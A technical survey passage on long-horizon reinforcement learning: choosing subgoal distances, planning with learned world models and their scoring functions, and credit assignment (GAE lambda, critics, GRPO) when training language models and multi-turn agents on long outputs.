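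Two measurements on a trained agent can narrow the choice of k, the number of steps to the subgoal. The shortest usable distance is the smallest k at which the value usually orders states k steps apart correctly when the goal is far away. The longest is the largest k at which the low-level policy can reach recorded states k steps ahead before its success rate starts to fall. Any distance between the two is worth trying. If the shortest usable distance is greater than the longest, no single k will work, and the long-range value needs retraining with a method such as OTA. In a maze, graph search is an alternative.

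The agent's behaviour also shows when subgoals are at the wrong distance. If they are too close, their direction tends to change from one step to the next, and the agent wanders even though it can reach each one. If they are too far, the agent may get stuck at a corner on the way, even when the subgoals lie on the right route. Subgoals inside walls or objects suggest a fault in the model that proposes them, or guidance that is too strong.

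The number of recorded steps between two states can overstate the distance between them if the recorded path wanders. A state 25 steps later in a recording might be only 5 steps away for a competent agent, so the high-level policy learns to propose subgoals that are too close. Zhou and Kao acknowledge this limitation in SAW and in hierarchical methods generally. Increasing k helps, and so does choosing training subgoals by distances estimated from the values instead of by recorded steps.

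Sometimes no subgoal distance works because the problem is proposing subgoals at all, as seems to be the case in some tasks with objects. If a flat policy beats a two-level one at every distance k, training a flat policy by policy bootstrapping is better than further tuning.

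## Planning with a learned world model when the goal is far

A world model predicts what follows from a sequence of actions, so an agent can use one to compare many short plans before it moves. If the goal is 1,000 steps away and each plan covers 25, every plan ends far short of the goal. The agent then needs a way to score which end state is the best place to continue from.

### How the planner chooses its actions

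Most of the systems below see camera images, and the goal is an image too. They repeat the following loop:

1. An encoder network turns the current image and the goal image into lists of numbers, called latent representations.
2. The planner draws a few hundred random action sequences, and the world model predicts the representation at the end of each.
3. The planner scores each predicted end state against the goal.
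4. It keeps the best sequences, draws new ones similar to them, and goes back to scoring.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, the agent executes the first actions of the best sequence, takes a new image and starts again.

This way of refining the sequences is called the cross-entropy method (CEM). Several of the studies below use LeWorldModel (LeWM), a 2026 world model that comes with a CEM planner. In each of 30 rounds, the planner scores 300 sequences and keeps the best 30, so it scores 9,000 sequences per decision, each 25 steps long.

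When the agent has rewards and a learned value, the score of a plan with H steps is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\gamma^k r_{k+1}+\gamma^H V(s_H)$$

where $s_H$ is the predicted end state. If the only reward is at the goal, or every step costs the same, the sum on the left is identical for all plans that fall short of the goal. The value of the end state then decides the choice alone. With a goal 200 steps away and plans of 25 steps, the world model contributes nothing about the other 175.

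### How far to look ahead

The same idea is older than learned world models, and control engineers call it receding-horizon planning or model predictive control. *Planning with a Receding Horizon for Manipulation in Clutter* (Bejjani, Papallas and colleagues, 2018) describes its two extremes. A planner that simulates zero steps relies entirely on the value, and one that simulates the whole way to the goal doesn't need a value.

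The robot had to push a box to a target area without disturbing two other boxes, which usually took 20 to 30 actions. A physics simulator served as the model. The value was first trained on solutions from a slow conventional planner, then improved by reinforcement learning. The table gives success rates, with computing time per successful run in brackets.

| Steps imagined | Original value | Improved value |
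|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48% (0.7 s) | 52% (0.6 s) |
| 3 | 78% (5.8 s) | 89% (7.9 s) |
| 6 | 88% (17.7 s) | 94% (21.2 s) |

Planning three steps ahead with the improved value worked as well as planning six steps ahead with the original value, and took less than half the time. Deeper search and a more accurate value can therefore partly replace each other. The six-step planner also tried six sequences per decision instead of three, so its gain isn't due to depth alone.

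Replanning matters too. When Bejjani and colleagues slightly changed the boxes' shape, friction and density, the conventional planner's success rate fell from 98% to 25%, because the robot followed its plan without observing the scene again. The six-step planner's success rate fell only from 88% to 86%.

Looking ahead extends the reach of a learned value in the same way that subgoals do, by comparing states that are farther apart. In the earlier example with γ = 0.99, a 25-step plan extends the reach to about 560 steps, as a subgoal 25 steps ahead would. However, a planner that picks the highest of 9,000 scores tends to pick one that is too high because of error. If the errors were independent and normally distributed, the largest would be nearly four standard deviations, and the reach would fall to about 430 steps. Similar end states share much of their error, so the actual drop should be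 smaller. Longer plans also add more error from the world model.

TD-MPC2 (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2024) became the standard method of this kind. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ranks it among the strongest model-based agents for continuous control as of the mid-2020s. It learns the encoder, world model, reward predictor, critic and policy together, and plans over a short horizon, using a learned value to score the final state. To limit overestimation, it trains five critics and builds each target from the lower estimate of two chosen at random (*Think Fast, Plan Selectively*, 2026). According to *EfficientTDMPC* (2026), this family of methods also trains its values on states generated by the world model, because the planner must score such states.

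Planning can improve the learned value as well as make up for its errors. *Dream-MPC* (2026) used a stronger agent's behaviour to test TD-MPC2's critics on a simulated running dog. Critics from a version trained without planning gave every episode almost the same value, which was much too low. When the agent planned during training, the critics' values were still too low but much closer to correct, probably because planning had led the agent to better actions.

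A planner can also use the learned value at points before the end of the plan. *Value Function-Guided MPPI for Hierarchical Planning and Control in Off-Road Autonomous Navigation* (2026) scores every waypoint of a vehicle's short path, not just the last one, with a learned value.

### Distance between representations is not a value

LeWM and many other recent planners have no value function. They score a plan by the squared distance between the predicted representation and the goal's:

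$$\lVert \hat z_H - z_{goal}\rVert^2$$

This distance measures the difference between the encoder's representations of two images, which need not match the number of steps between the images. It involves no reward, discount factor or bootstrapping, so discounting and accumulated TD error can't explain its failures, and the usual remedies, such as raising γ or using n-step returns, don't apply.

The difference between two images can be a poor measure of how many steps separate them. If the images show a small ball in a maze, their pixels differ more as the two ball positions overlap less, but once the positions no longer overlap, the difference is about the same whether they are 10 steps apart or 500. Learned encoders do better in principle, but their training doesn't guarantee it. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (Sommer and Schilling, 2026) proves that even when a world model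 predicts perfectly, either of two goals can look closer in its latent space. Suppose one goal differs from the current state by (3, 0) and another by (0, 4), so the first looks closer. Multiplying the first coordinate by 10 everywhere, and adjusting the predictor to match, leaves every prediction equally accurate but makes the second goal look closer.

The evidence on how often this happens comes mostly from 2026 preprints that test simulated navigation and manipulation, some in only one or two environments.

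Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, measured the distance directly in TwoRoom, where an agent has to pass through a door in a dividing wall. He used a reproduction of LeWM that reached 94% of goals 25 recorded steps away but only 26% of those 100 steps away. He encoded real images of the agent at different positions, so prediction errors did not affect the measurement.

| True distance (arena units) | Average distance between representations |
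|---|---|
| 0–20 | 15.9 |
| 40–60 | 19.7 |
| 80–100 | 20.6 |
| 120–150 | 20.6 |
| 150–300 | 19.9 |

The planner's estimate of the distance to the goal levels off beyond about 80 units and falls beyond about 120, so moving away from the goal can improve the score. This matches the agent's behaviour. In 26 of its 37 failures at the longer range, the agent ended farther from the goal than it began.

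The world model itself was accurate enough. When it predicted the outcome of 75 steps of recorded actions, its error was 19% of the error from assuming that nothing had moved, and the planner never used predictions more than 25 steps ahead.

In *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors*, Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) found the same loss of direction in other environments. They took pairs of recorded states, one closer to the goal than the other, and counted how often the closer state also had the smaller representation distance to the goal. In a medium-sized PointMaze, it did 99% of the time at one move (five steps) from the goal, but 59% of the time at six moves. A goal 200 steps away was typically 34 moves away by the shortest recorded route. Distances computed from raw pixels and from several large pretrained encoders stopped giving the right order at a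 similar range, so an undertrained encoder is an unlikely cause.

They also found a failure that doesn't depend on distance. A robot arm usually takes up much more of the image than the object it handles. In nine simulated manipulation tasks, moving only the hand by 5 cm changed the score 2.6 to 14 times as much as leaving the object off target. The planner can therefore rank a correct arm pose above a finished task.

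### Changing only the score

Singh kept the encoder and world model fixed and tried two other scores. The first was the distance between the agent's positions, calculated from the representation with a linear formula. The second came from a small network trained to predict how many steps separated two frames of a recording. At 100 recorded steps, the linear score raised the success rate from 26% to 88%, and the learned score raised it to 98%.

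The learned score tracked straight-line distance less accurately than the original score but worked better for planning. Among pairs of states the same straight-line distance apart, it rated those on opposite sides of the wall as 24% farther apart on average than those on the same side, while the original score rated them as 4% closer. The learned score is close to an undiscounted value because it estimates the number of steps from recorded arrival times.

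The result was different with LeWM's released weights. The linear score raised success from 14% to 70%, but the learned one reached only 34%. This world model's predictions were less accurate, and a score trained only on encoded images made errors 74% larger on imagined states. Training it on imagined states as well reduced the increase to 11%, and the 34% was measured after that change. A simple score can therefore be safer when the world model is inaccurate.

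Singh concludes that planning no longer depended on the horizon, but the goals tested were too close to show this. With the learned score, the agent usually arrived in 24 to 49 steps, so goals recorded 100 steps away were only one or two planning horizons away. The study also covers a single environment, with 50 attempts per comparison and one training run per model. The results are strong evidence that the score was the problem in TwoRoom, but not that the same fix would work at 1,000 steps.

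*Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (Mylonas and Spyropoulos, 2026) corrects the score without using known distances. The agent started near each goal, where the original score worked, and collected successful attempts. A small added network learned from these attempts to score later observations as closer to the goal, and the agent then started from farther away. On 50 test cases per environment, success rose from 82% to 96% in a simple maze and from 54% to 98% in a two-room task. In the 23 two-room cases where the wall blocked the straight line to the goal, successes rose from 4 to 22. The method needs new attempts in the environment, more than 6,000 in the two-room task, so a purely offline agent can't use it.

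### Giving the planner a closer target

Another repair keeps the score and changes what the planner aims at. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Aim Short to Reach Far*, explain why this can be necessary even with perfect predictions and a perfect search. In their example, the agent moves along a curve through the points (s, s²) towards the goal at s = 2, by at most 1/8 in s per action. The squared distance to the goal is

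$$(s-2)^2+(s^2-4)^2$$

At s = −1.5 this is 15.3. It rises to 18 at s = −1 and peaks at about 20.6 near s = −0.3 before it falls. A planner that simulates five actions ahead finds only end states farther from the goal than its starting point, so it never moves. It would have to simulate 17 actions to find a closer end state. With a nearby point on the curve as its target, five actions are enough.

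The method, Anchored Planning, searches the recordings for a stretch that begins like the current image and ends like the goal image, then plans towards the frame five steps into that stretch. In tests with LeWM on four tasks with goals 100 to 150 steps away, using five-step plans, changing only the target from the final goal to this nearby frame raised the average success rate from 9% to 60%. LeWM's own planner, which plans 25 steps ahead, reached 27%. Two rounds of search towards the nearby target did better on every task than 30 rounds towards the final goal.

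Much of that guidance comes from the recordings. Copying the actions from the best-matching recording succeeded 83% of the time, more often than planning new ones did. The world model helped most when it was used to choose among eight recorded action sequences and the agent started slightly off the recorded path, raising success from 66% to 72%. The method also needs to be given the number of recorded steps to the goal. When Sakib and colleagues gave it a number that was off by a factor of two to three, its success in the medium maze fell from 80% to as low as 11%.

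Sakib and colleagues' method, Graph Anchors, doesn't need that number. It links recorded frames that follow one another or have very similar representations, finds the shortest route to the goal through these links, and aims for the frame six moves ahead. This resembles the graph search in the previous section, but the agent chooses its actions with a world model, and no learned value sets the lengths of the links.

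In the medium PointMaze with goals 200 steps away, changing only the planner's target raised success from 12% to 85%. A planner that still aimed at the final goal, but scored each plan by its closest approach instead of its end state, got 9%. More search can't help much when the score ranks distant states almost at random. Doubling the length of the plans and more than tripling their number raised this planner's success only to 28%, while Graph Anchors reached 89% in the same runs.

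The target has to stay within the range where the score is reliable. When the target was 12 moves ahead instead of six, success fell from 83% to 35%. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) reports a similar result for robot actions, with a model's guidance reliable only when the target lay within the imagined trajectory or slightly beyond it. A predictor 81 times as large made better predictions but didn't extend that range. Extending the imagined trajectory far enough to reach the goal raised success from 30% to 47% with the same amount of computation.

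Nearby targets alone weren't enough to push a T-shaped block to its goal. The shortest route often jumped between recordings in which the block lay in slightly different places, and no recorded push connected those places. Tripling the weight of these jumps in the route search raised success at 150 steps from 30% to 72%. The settings for contact tasks worked poorly in the large PointMaze, where they gave 13% success, compared with 87% for the navigation settings. Graph Anchors also needs recordings that cover the route, though in the medium maze it still succeeded 63% of the time with 1% of the recordings.

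### Training a value for the planner

A learned value can guide planning when no recorded route is available as a target. Sommer and Schilling trained a goal-conditioned critic by offline TD learning and used it to score the end states of plans. The table gives success rates in percent for CEM when only the score changes. PLDM is a world model of the same general kind as LeWM.

| Task | World model | Representation distance | Learned critic |
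|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom, 100 steps | LeWM | 13 | 73 |
| TwoRoom, 100 steps | PLDM | 52 | 49 |
| Cube, 100 steps | LeWM | 58 | 78 |
| Reacher, 25 steps | LeWM | 99 | 88 |

(Doing nothing already succeeds 45% of the time on the Cube task, so the scores there look better than they are.)

The critic worsened performance on Reacher, a two-jointed arm whose goals lay within the 25 steps that the planner looked ahead. Representation distance was already a good guide at that range, so a planner could use it near the goal and the critic farther away.

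A poor search method can also keep an agent from making full use of a good value. Sommer and Schilling's full method, RP1, replaces CEM with a network that learns to improve a plan using the critic's score and the score's derivatives with respect to the actions. With the same critic, RP1 reached 99% on the 100-step TwoRoom task with LeWM and 94% with PLDM, using nine imagined plans per decision instead of 9,000. It has to be retrained for each world model and goal distance.

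*VPFlow* (Hu and Xu, 2026) goes further and trains the world model itself only to predict values. For each recorded sequence of actions, the model predicts the states that follow, and the value of each predicted state has to match the discounted return from the real one. The predicted state doesn't have to resemble the real state in any other way. On 17 OGBench datasets with exact measurements, VPFlow averaged 63%, compared with 33% for the best of five flat methods without planning. On 13 image datasets, it averaged 38%, compared with 28%.

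The paper reports that VPFlow's prediction errors are often orders of magnitude larger than those of a version trained to predict the next representation. This comparison can mislead, because halving every number in a representation halves the error without improving any prediction. In one image task, that version had almost no error because its encoder had collapsed to nearly the same output for every image, and it never completed the task. Other world models include safeguards against such collapse. A better comparison is a test on Scene from images, where VPFlow had a larger error relative to the size of the representation but usually a smaller error in value.

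VPFlow doesn't settle how to plan over very long distances. Its values come from returns within single recordings, so, like SVL, it has difficulty joining short recordings into a long route. The results also don't include HumanoidMaze or methods that use subgoals.

Its search is as important as its world model. A policy turns random noise into actions that resemble the recorded ones, and the planner searches over the noise. Across all 30 datasets, the policy alone succeeded 28% of the time, and adding this search raised the rate to 52%. Using CEM to search over the actions directly succeeded only 10% of the time. Hu and Xu attribute this to plans that depart from the recorded behaviour and score well because of errors in the estimated progress.

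### Telling a bad model from a bad score

Some failures come from the world model. Sommer and Schilling found that LeWM sometimes predicted that a gripper had picked up a cube when it had missed. A better score or search can't correct that error. Retraining the world model on the agent's failed attempts raised success on the 25-step Cube task from 93% to 95% with LeWM and from 85% to 93% with PLDM.

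In a simulator, researchers can test the world model and the score separately. From the same starting states, they can generate candidate plans and execute each one to get its real end state. They can then choose a plan by applying the original score to the real end states, which removes the model's errors from the choice. Next, they can choose by the true remaining distance from each imagined end state to the goal, which removes the score's errors. This distance has to follow the available routes instead of cutting through walls, and a simple formula fitted to the representation, like Singh's, can extract the position from an imagined state. In each case, they should check whether the chosen plan actually brings the agent closer to the goal.

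| Original score, real end states | True distance, imagined end states | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses badly | Chooses well | The score |
| Chooses well | Chooses badly | The world model |
| Chooses well | Chooses well | The score doesn't work on imagined states, or the search exploits errors |
| Chooses badly | Chooses badly | Both, or none of the candidate plans is any good |

If both choices are bad, measuring the true distance from each plan's real end state to the goal shows whether any plan in the set makes progress. If none does, the search needs better candidate plans.

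Sakib and colleagues ran a version of the first test on the manipulation tasks. With the simulator's exact dynamics in place of the world model, planning with the original score solved none of 72 episodes. Planning with the same score toward a frame 20 steps ahead in a demonstration of the same episode solved 65.

Without a simulator, recordings allow a rougher check. The first test encodes the real frames along a good route and checks whether the score improves towards the goal. In the second, the model predicts the results of the same recorded actions, and its predictions are compared with the encoded frames and with a baseline that assumes nothing moves. For manipulation, the moments of contact should be checked separately, because a model can predict the arm almost perfectly and still be wrong about whether the arm is holding the cube.

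## Training language models on long outputs

A language model writes one token at a time, each a word or part of a word. On a hard maths problem, it may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it gives an answer. A program then checks the answer and gives one reward for the whole output. In reinforcement learning terms, the state is the question plus the tokens written so far, and each new token is an action. A reward that comes after 10,000 tokens is more steps away than the goal of any OGBench task.

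Here, PPO uses the critic's estimates during training to determine which tokens to make more likely, so a bad critic does harm at that stage. The finished model doesn't use the critic when it writes, which means a bad critic can't misdirect it then.

Discounting is rarely the problem, because γ is usually 1 in this setting. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the true value of an unfinished output is the probability that the model will answer correctly. A good idea can raise that probability as much 5,000 tokens from the end as 50 tokens from it.

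### A second kind of fading

PPO needs an advantage for each token. It normally uses generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, define as a weighted sum of TD errors:

$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l\ge0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l},\qquad \delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1. With λ = 0, the advantage is the TD error at that token alone, so it depends heavily on the critic. With λ = 1 and γ = 1, the later values cancel, leaving the final reward minus V(s_t). This estimate adds no bias but is noisier.

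λ is commonly set to 0.95. The final reward then directly enters the advantage of a token T−t steps before the end with a weight of $0.95^{T-t}$, which is about 0.006 for a token 100 steps before the end and 5 × 10⁻²³ for one 1,000 steps before it.

An accurate critic would make up for the missing reward. Suppose a token 1,000 steps from the end raises the chance of a correct answer from 50% to 60%. An accurate critic's value rises by 0.1 at that token, which produces a TD error of 0.1 with a weight of 1. If the critic instead outputs 0.5 until the last few tokens, the TD error is zero and the token gets almost no credit. Schulman and colleagues note that a λ below 1 adds bias only when the value is inaccurate, whereas a γ below 1 adds bias even when the value is perfect.

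The critic often learns from targets that use the same λ. With λ = 0.95, those targets extend about 20 tokens ahead on average, so the value at the start of a 10,000-token output depends on a chain of roughly 500 estimates. Errors can build up along this chain, as in the combination lock, even though the correct values don't shrink with distance from the reward.

### Why PPO's outputs got shorter

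Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, studied this problem at ByteDance. (CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer.) They taught the language model Qwen2.5 32B a reasoning format with a few dozen examples, then trained it with PPO, mostly on maths. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earned −1. At the start of training, the model's outputs became much shorter and its scores on test problems fell.

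The reward depended only on the final answer, so it was unlikely to favour short outputs. But when Yuan and colleagues plotted the advantages by position, earlier tokens had more inflated ones. They attribute this to the common practice of initialising the critic from a reward model, a network trained to score finished outputs. Such a network tends to give unfinished text a low score, which rises as the text nears completion. Each rise produces a positive TD error whether or not the token helped.

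A steady rise in the scores wouldn't fully explain the pattern. With λ = 0.95, the advantage depends mostly on the next few dozen tokens, so a steady rise would inflate the advantages of early and middle tokens about equally. The scores probably rose faster near the start.

Their method, value-calibrated PPO (VC-PPO), makes two changes:

- Before PPO starts, the language model writes outputs without learning from them, and the critic trains on the rewards they receive, with λ = 1. After this pretraining, the outputs no longer collapsed.
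- During PPO, the critic's targets keep λ = 1, so the final reward reaches every token at full strength. The advantages that train the language model use λ = 0.95 to limit noise.

Yuan and colleagues argue that the critic can tolerate λ = 1 because its target is a single bounded reward, not a long sum of noisy ones. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). GRPO, explained below, has no critic.

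| Method | 8,000-token context | 16,000-token context |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6 | – |
| GRPO | 35.8 | 38.9 |
| VC-PPO | 41.9 | 48.8 |

The paper's headline result is a rise from 5.6 to 49.0, but those scores come from different context lengths. When both are measured at 8,000 tokens, the rise is from 5.6 to 41.9. VC-PPO's lead over GRPO disappears outside maths. At 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO scored 48.8 to GRPO's 49.4 on a set of science questions, and 12.8 to GRPO's 12.6 on programming problems.

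### What the choice of λ shows about the critic

Yuan and colleagues fixed the critic's λ at 1 and varied the λ used for the language model's advantages. The AIME score was 34.3 at λ = 0.9, 41.3 at 0.95, 41.9 at 0.99 and 29.4 at 1. At λ = 0.99, the final reward has a direct weight of only 0.00004 for a token 1,000 tokens from the end, so the training signal for tokens that far back had to come almost entirely from the critic. The lower score at λ = 1 suggests that the critic's estimates were useful. The model may also have learned little from the early tokens and improved mainly through later ones.

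The evidence that the critic needs λ = 1 is weaker. The version without separate settings has the same two AIME scores and science score as the run with λ = 1 for the language model. If they are the same run, both networks used λ = 1, and the comparison does not test a lower λ for the critic.

Yuan and colleagues also claim that an arbitrary value function adds no bias to the policy gradient. That is true of the value subtracted at the current token. But when λ is below 1, the estimate also contains the values of later tokens, and Schulman and colleagues show that errors in those values add bias.

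### Adjusting λ to the length of the output

Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, keep the pretrained critic and the separate settings, and let λ depend on the output's length $l$:

$$\lambda_{policy}=1-\frac{1}{0.05\,l}$$

This gives 0.98 for 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for 10,000. The advantage's horizon is then about 5% of the output, whatever its length. The final reward's direct weight at the first token is still only about e⁻²⁰, or two billionths, so the method relies on the critic for most of the output.

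The other four of VAPO's seven changes to PPO are a higher limit on how much a token's probability can rise in one update, equal weight for every token in a batch, extra imitation of correct outputs, and more outputs per question. The table shows scores on the 2024 AIME.

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5 |
| VAPO without critic pretraining | 11 |
| VAPO without separate λ settings | 33 |
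| VAPO without length-adjusted λ | 45 |
| DAPO, a method without a critic | 50 |
| VAPO | 60 |

Removing any one of the other four changes lowered the score by 5 to 14 points. The drops for all seven changes add up to 123 points, more than twice the total gain of 55, so the changes depend on one another and the gain can't be divided among them. Yue and colleagues report that three repeated runs all peaked at 60 to 61.

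The drop to 33 is better evidence for a high critic λ than the earlier comparison, because Yue and colleagues attribute it to the reward signal decaying as it propagates back. The drop to 11 shows that how the critic is initialized matters even more. But neither paper shows how far back the critic is accurate, because neither compares its values with true success rates at different distances from the end.

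To test the critic, researchers can have the model finish the same partial output many times and compare the share of correct answers with the critic's value. This is simple but takes a lot of compute. With 100 completions, the standard error of that share is at most five percentage points. Repeating the test at several distances from the end would show where the critic stops being useful. Higher AIME scores don't show this, or that a model can carry out a long project.

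### Does λ = 1 work everywhere?

Other groups have had success with λ = 1 throughout. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that on a set of maths problems, PPO with λ = 0.95 did considerably worse than GRPO, but with λ = 1 it came close. According to the survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), Open-Reasoner-Zero found ordinary PPO stable with λ = γ = 1, and Logic-RL found that PPO with the same settings clearly beat GRPO, though only on one set of logic puzzles.

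Training with λ = 1 can fail. In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), PPO with λ = 1 became unstable when trained on four olympiad problems, with returns growing exponentially from about step 100. Training with λ below 1 was stable on eight other problems. Both training sets are tiny and they contain different problems, so we can't infer from them how often λ = 1 fails. For a new training run, it is reasonable to start with λ = 1 for the critic and between 0.95 and 1 for the policy.

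### Doing without a critic

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, avoids the problem by comparing whole outputs. The model answers the same question several times, and each output's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token in an output gets the same advantage.

Suppose two of eight answers are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so every token in a correct output gets 1.73 and every token in a wrong one gets −0.58. A false start in a correct output also gets 1.73, and a good idea gets −0.58 if a later arithmetic slip makes the answer wrong.

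When a language model is trained without a critic, the final reward applies to the first token as strongly as to the last, and no value estimate can pass errors back to earlier tokens. Omitting the critic also saves memory and computation, since it is typically as large as the language model, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

The drawback is that separating helpful tokens from harmless or harmful ones requires averaging over many outputs. Suppose one choice of token leads to a correct answer 51% of the time and another 50%. It takes about 5,000 outputs with each choice for the difference to equal one standard error. A perfect critic would show the difference immediately. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often uses far more samples per prompt than PPO. If all the answers to a question are correct, or all are wrong, their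 advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

*DeepSeekMath* also tried rewarding each reasoning step, as scored by a separate network. A token's advantage is then the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onwards. This method did better than a single final reward in tests on a 1.3-billion-parameter model. It gives different tokens different credit without a critic, but any error in a step's score also affects the tokens before it.

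### When the policy gradient itself is tiny

Even without a critic, a single final reward can give a model almost nothing to learn from. In *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) prove this for a task in which a model must apply L instructions in the right order. Each instruction changes one of d possible states into another. The model earns a reward of 1 if its final state is correct and 0 otherwise.

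The model is a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. One part is fixed and can carry out any single instruction almost perfectly. The other part, called attention, has to learn which instruction to apply at each step, and starts by weighting all the instructions equally.

Training provably succeeds up to a length $C_B$ that depends on the fixed part. Beyond $2C_B$, while attention is still close to its starting point, the model scores about 1/d, no better than guessing. No entry in the policy gradient is then larger than

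$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{1}{L_{max}}\right)d^{-\Omega(L)}$$

where $L_{max}$ is the greatest possible length. The $\Omega(L)$ means that the exponent grows at least in proportion to L, so the bound shrinks exponentially as the task gets longer.

The gradient here is tiny because a correct first step hardly helps a model that will guess the rest. There is no discount and no critic, unlike in the corridor, where the values fade with distance even though the agent will walk straight to the goal. A perfect critic wouldn't fix the tiny gradient, because subtracting a value from the reward makes the gradient less noisy but leaves its average unchanged.

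The proof makes the strong assumptions that the number of states is very large, that the order of the instructions matters, and that applying them in the wrong order almost never gives the right final state. L counts reasoning steps, not tokens. A pretrained language model usually starts with some ability to combine steps, so the theorem can't predict the output length at which the model's training would fail.

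Huang and colleagues also prove that two methods work at lengths where the final reward alone gives almost no signal. One is supervised training on the correct state after every step. The other uses a final reward but trains on a mixture of short and long tasks. If each length in the mixture is only a few times the one before, progress on shorter tasks helps the model start on longer ones. If the gaps are large, training stalls for long periods before each jump in performance. Huang and colleagues saw similar patterns when they trained models to multiply numbers of different lengths.

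### Agents that act over many turns

A language model can also act as an agent, calling a tool, reading the result and deciding what to do next. If it takes 40 turns and writes 500 tokens in each, it writes 20,000 tokens in total. The final reward then has practically no direct weight in the first turn if λ is 0.95 per token, but a weight of about 0.14 if λ is 0.95 per turn. Treating a turn as one step is a form of temporal abstraction, like merging several steps in a maze into one.

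The effect of the discount factor also depends on whether it is applied per turn or per token. In an episode of about 40 turns, a discount of γ = 0.99 per turn leaves the first turn with about 68% of the final reward. Applying the same discount per token leaves almost none, and every extra sentence of reasoning makes the reward more distant.

Several 2026 methods assign credit by turn. *SAPO* (2026) calculates GAE over turns with a learned critic. It also trains the critic to predict action values, but doesn't use these predictions to calculate the advantage, so that their errors don't affect it directly. *VETTA* (2026) gives one critic two outputs, one for turns and one for tokens. It centres the token advantages within each response and combines them with the advantage of the whole turn, so tokens in the same turn can receive different credit.

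A critic has to supply most of this credit when the only reward comes at the end. As *T2SPO* (2026) sets out, the TD error at an earlier turn then comes entirely from the critic's values before and after that turn. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proves a limit on the damage from a faulty critic. If the value at the start of each turn is never off by more than ε, and episodes run to their true end, the resulting error in the advantage is at most

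$$\varepsilon\,(1-\lambda^{T-t})$$

With λ = 0.95, the limit is 0.23ε five turns before the end and 0.87ε forty turns before it. The limit never exceeds ε, but the proof takes ε as given, and ε may be larger for longer tasks.

Other methods avoid a learned critic but still assign different credit to different turns. *GAGPO* (2026) estimates the value of each step from a group of attempts, then passes the final reward back through those estimates. It reports faster early learning and less noisy advantages. *ProAct* (2026) adds Monte Carlo value estimates to a step-level version of GRPO, because ordinary GRPO gives every step in an attempt the same advantage.

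These designs don't show how accurate a critic remains over many turns, which γ works best, or whether rewards for individual turns help. The VC-PPO and VAPO results don't settle these points either, because they come from single answers to questions. An agent's chance of success also depends on what its tools return, which may be harder to predict than the rest of a maths solution. Researchers could run the test with repeated completions at the start of each turn, but only if they can restore the files, web pages and the rest of the environment to the same state every time.
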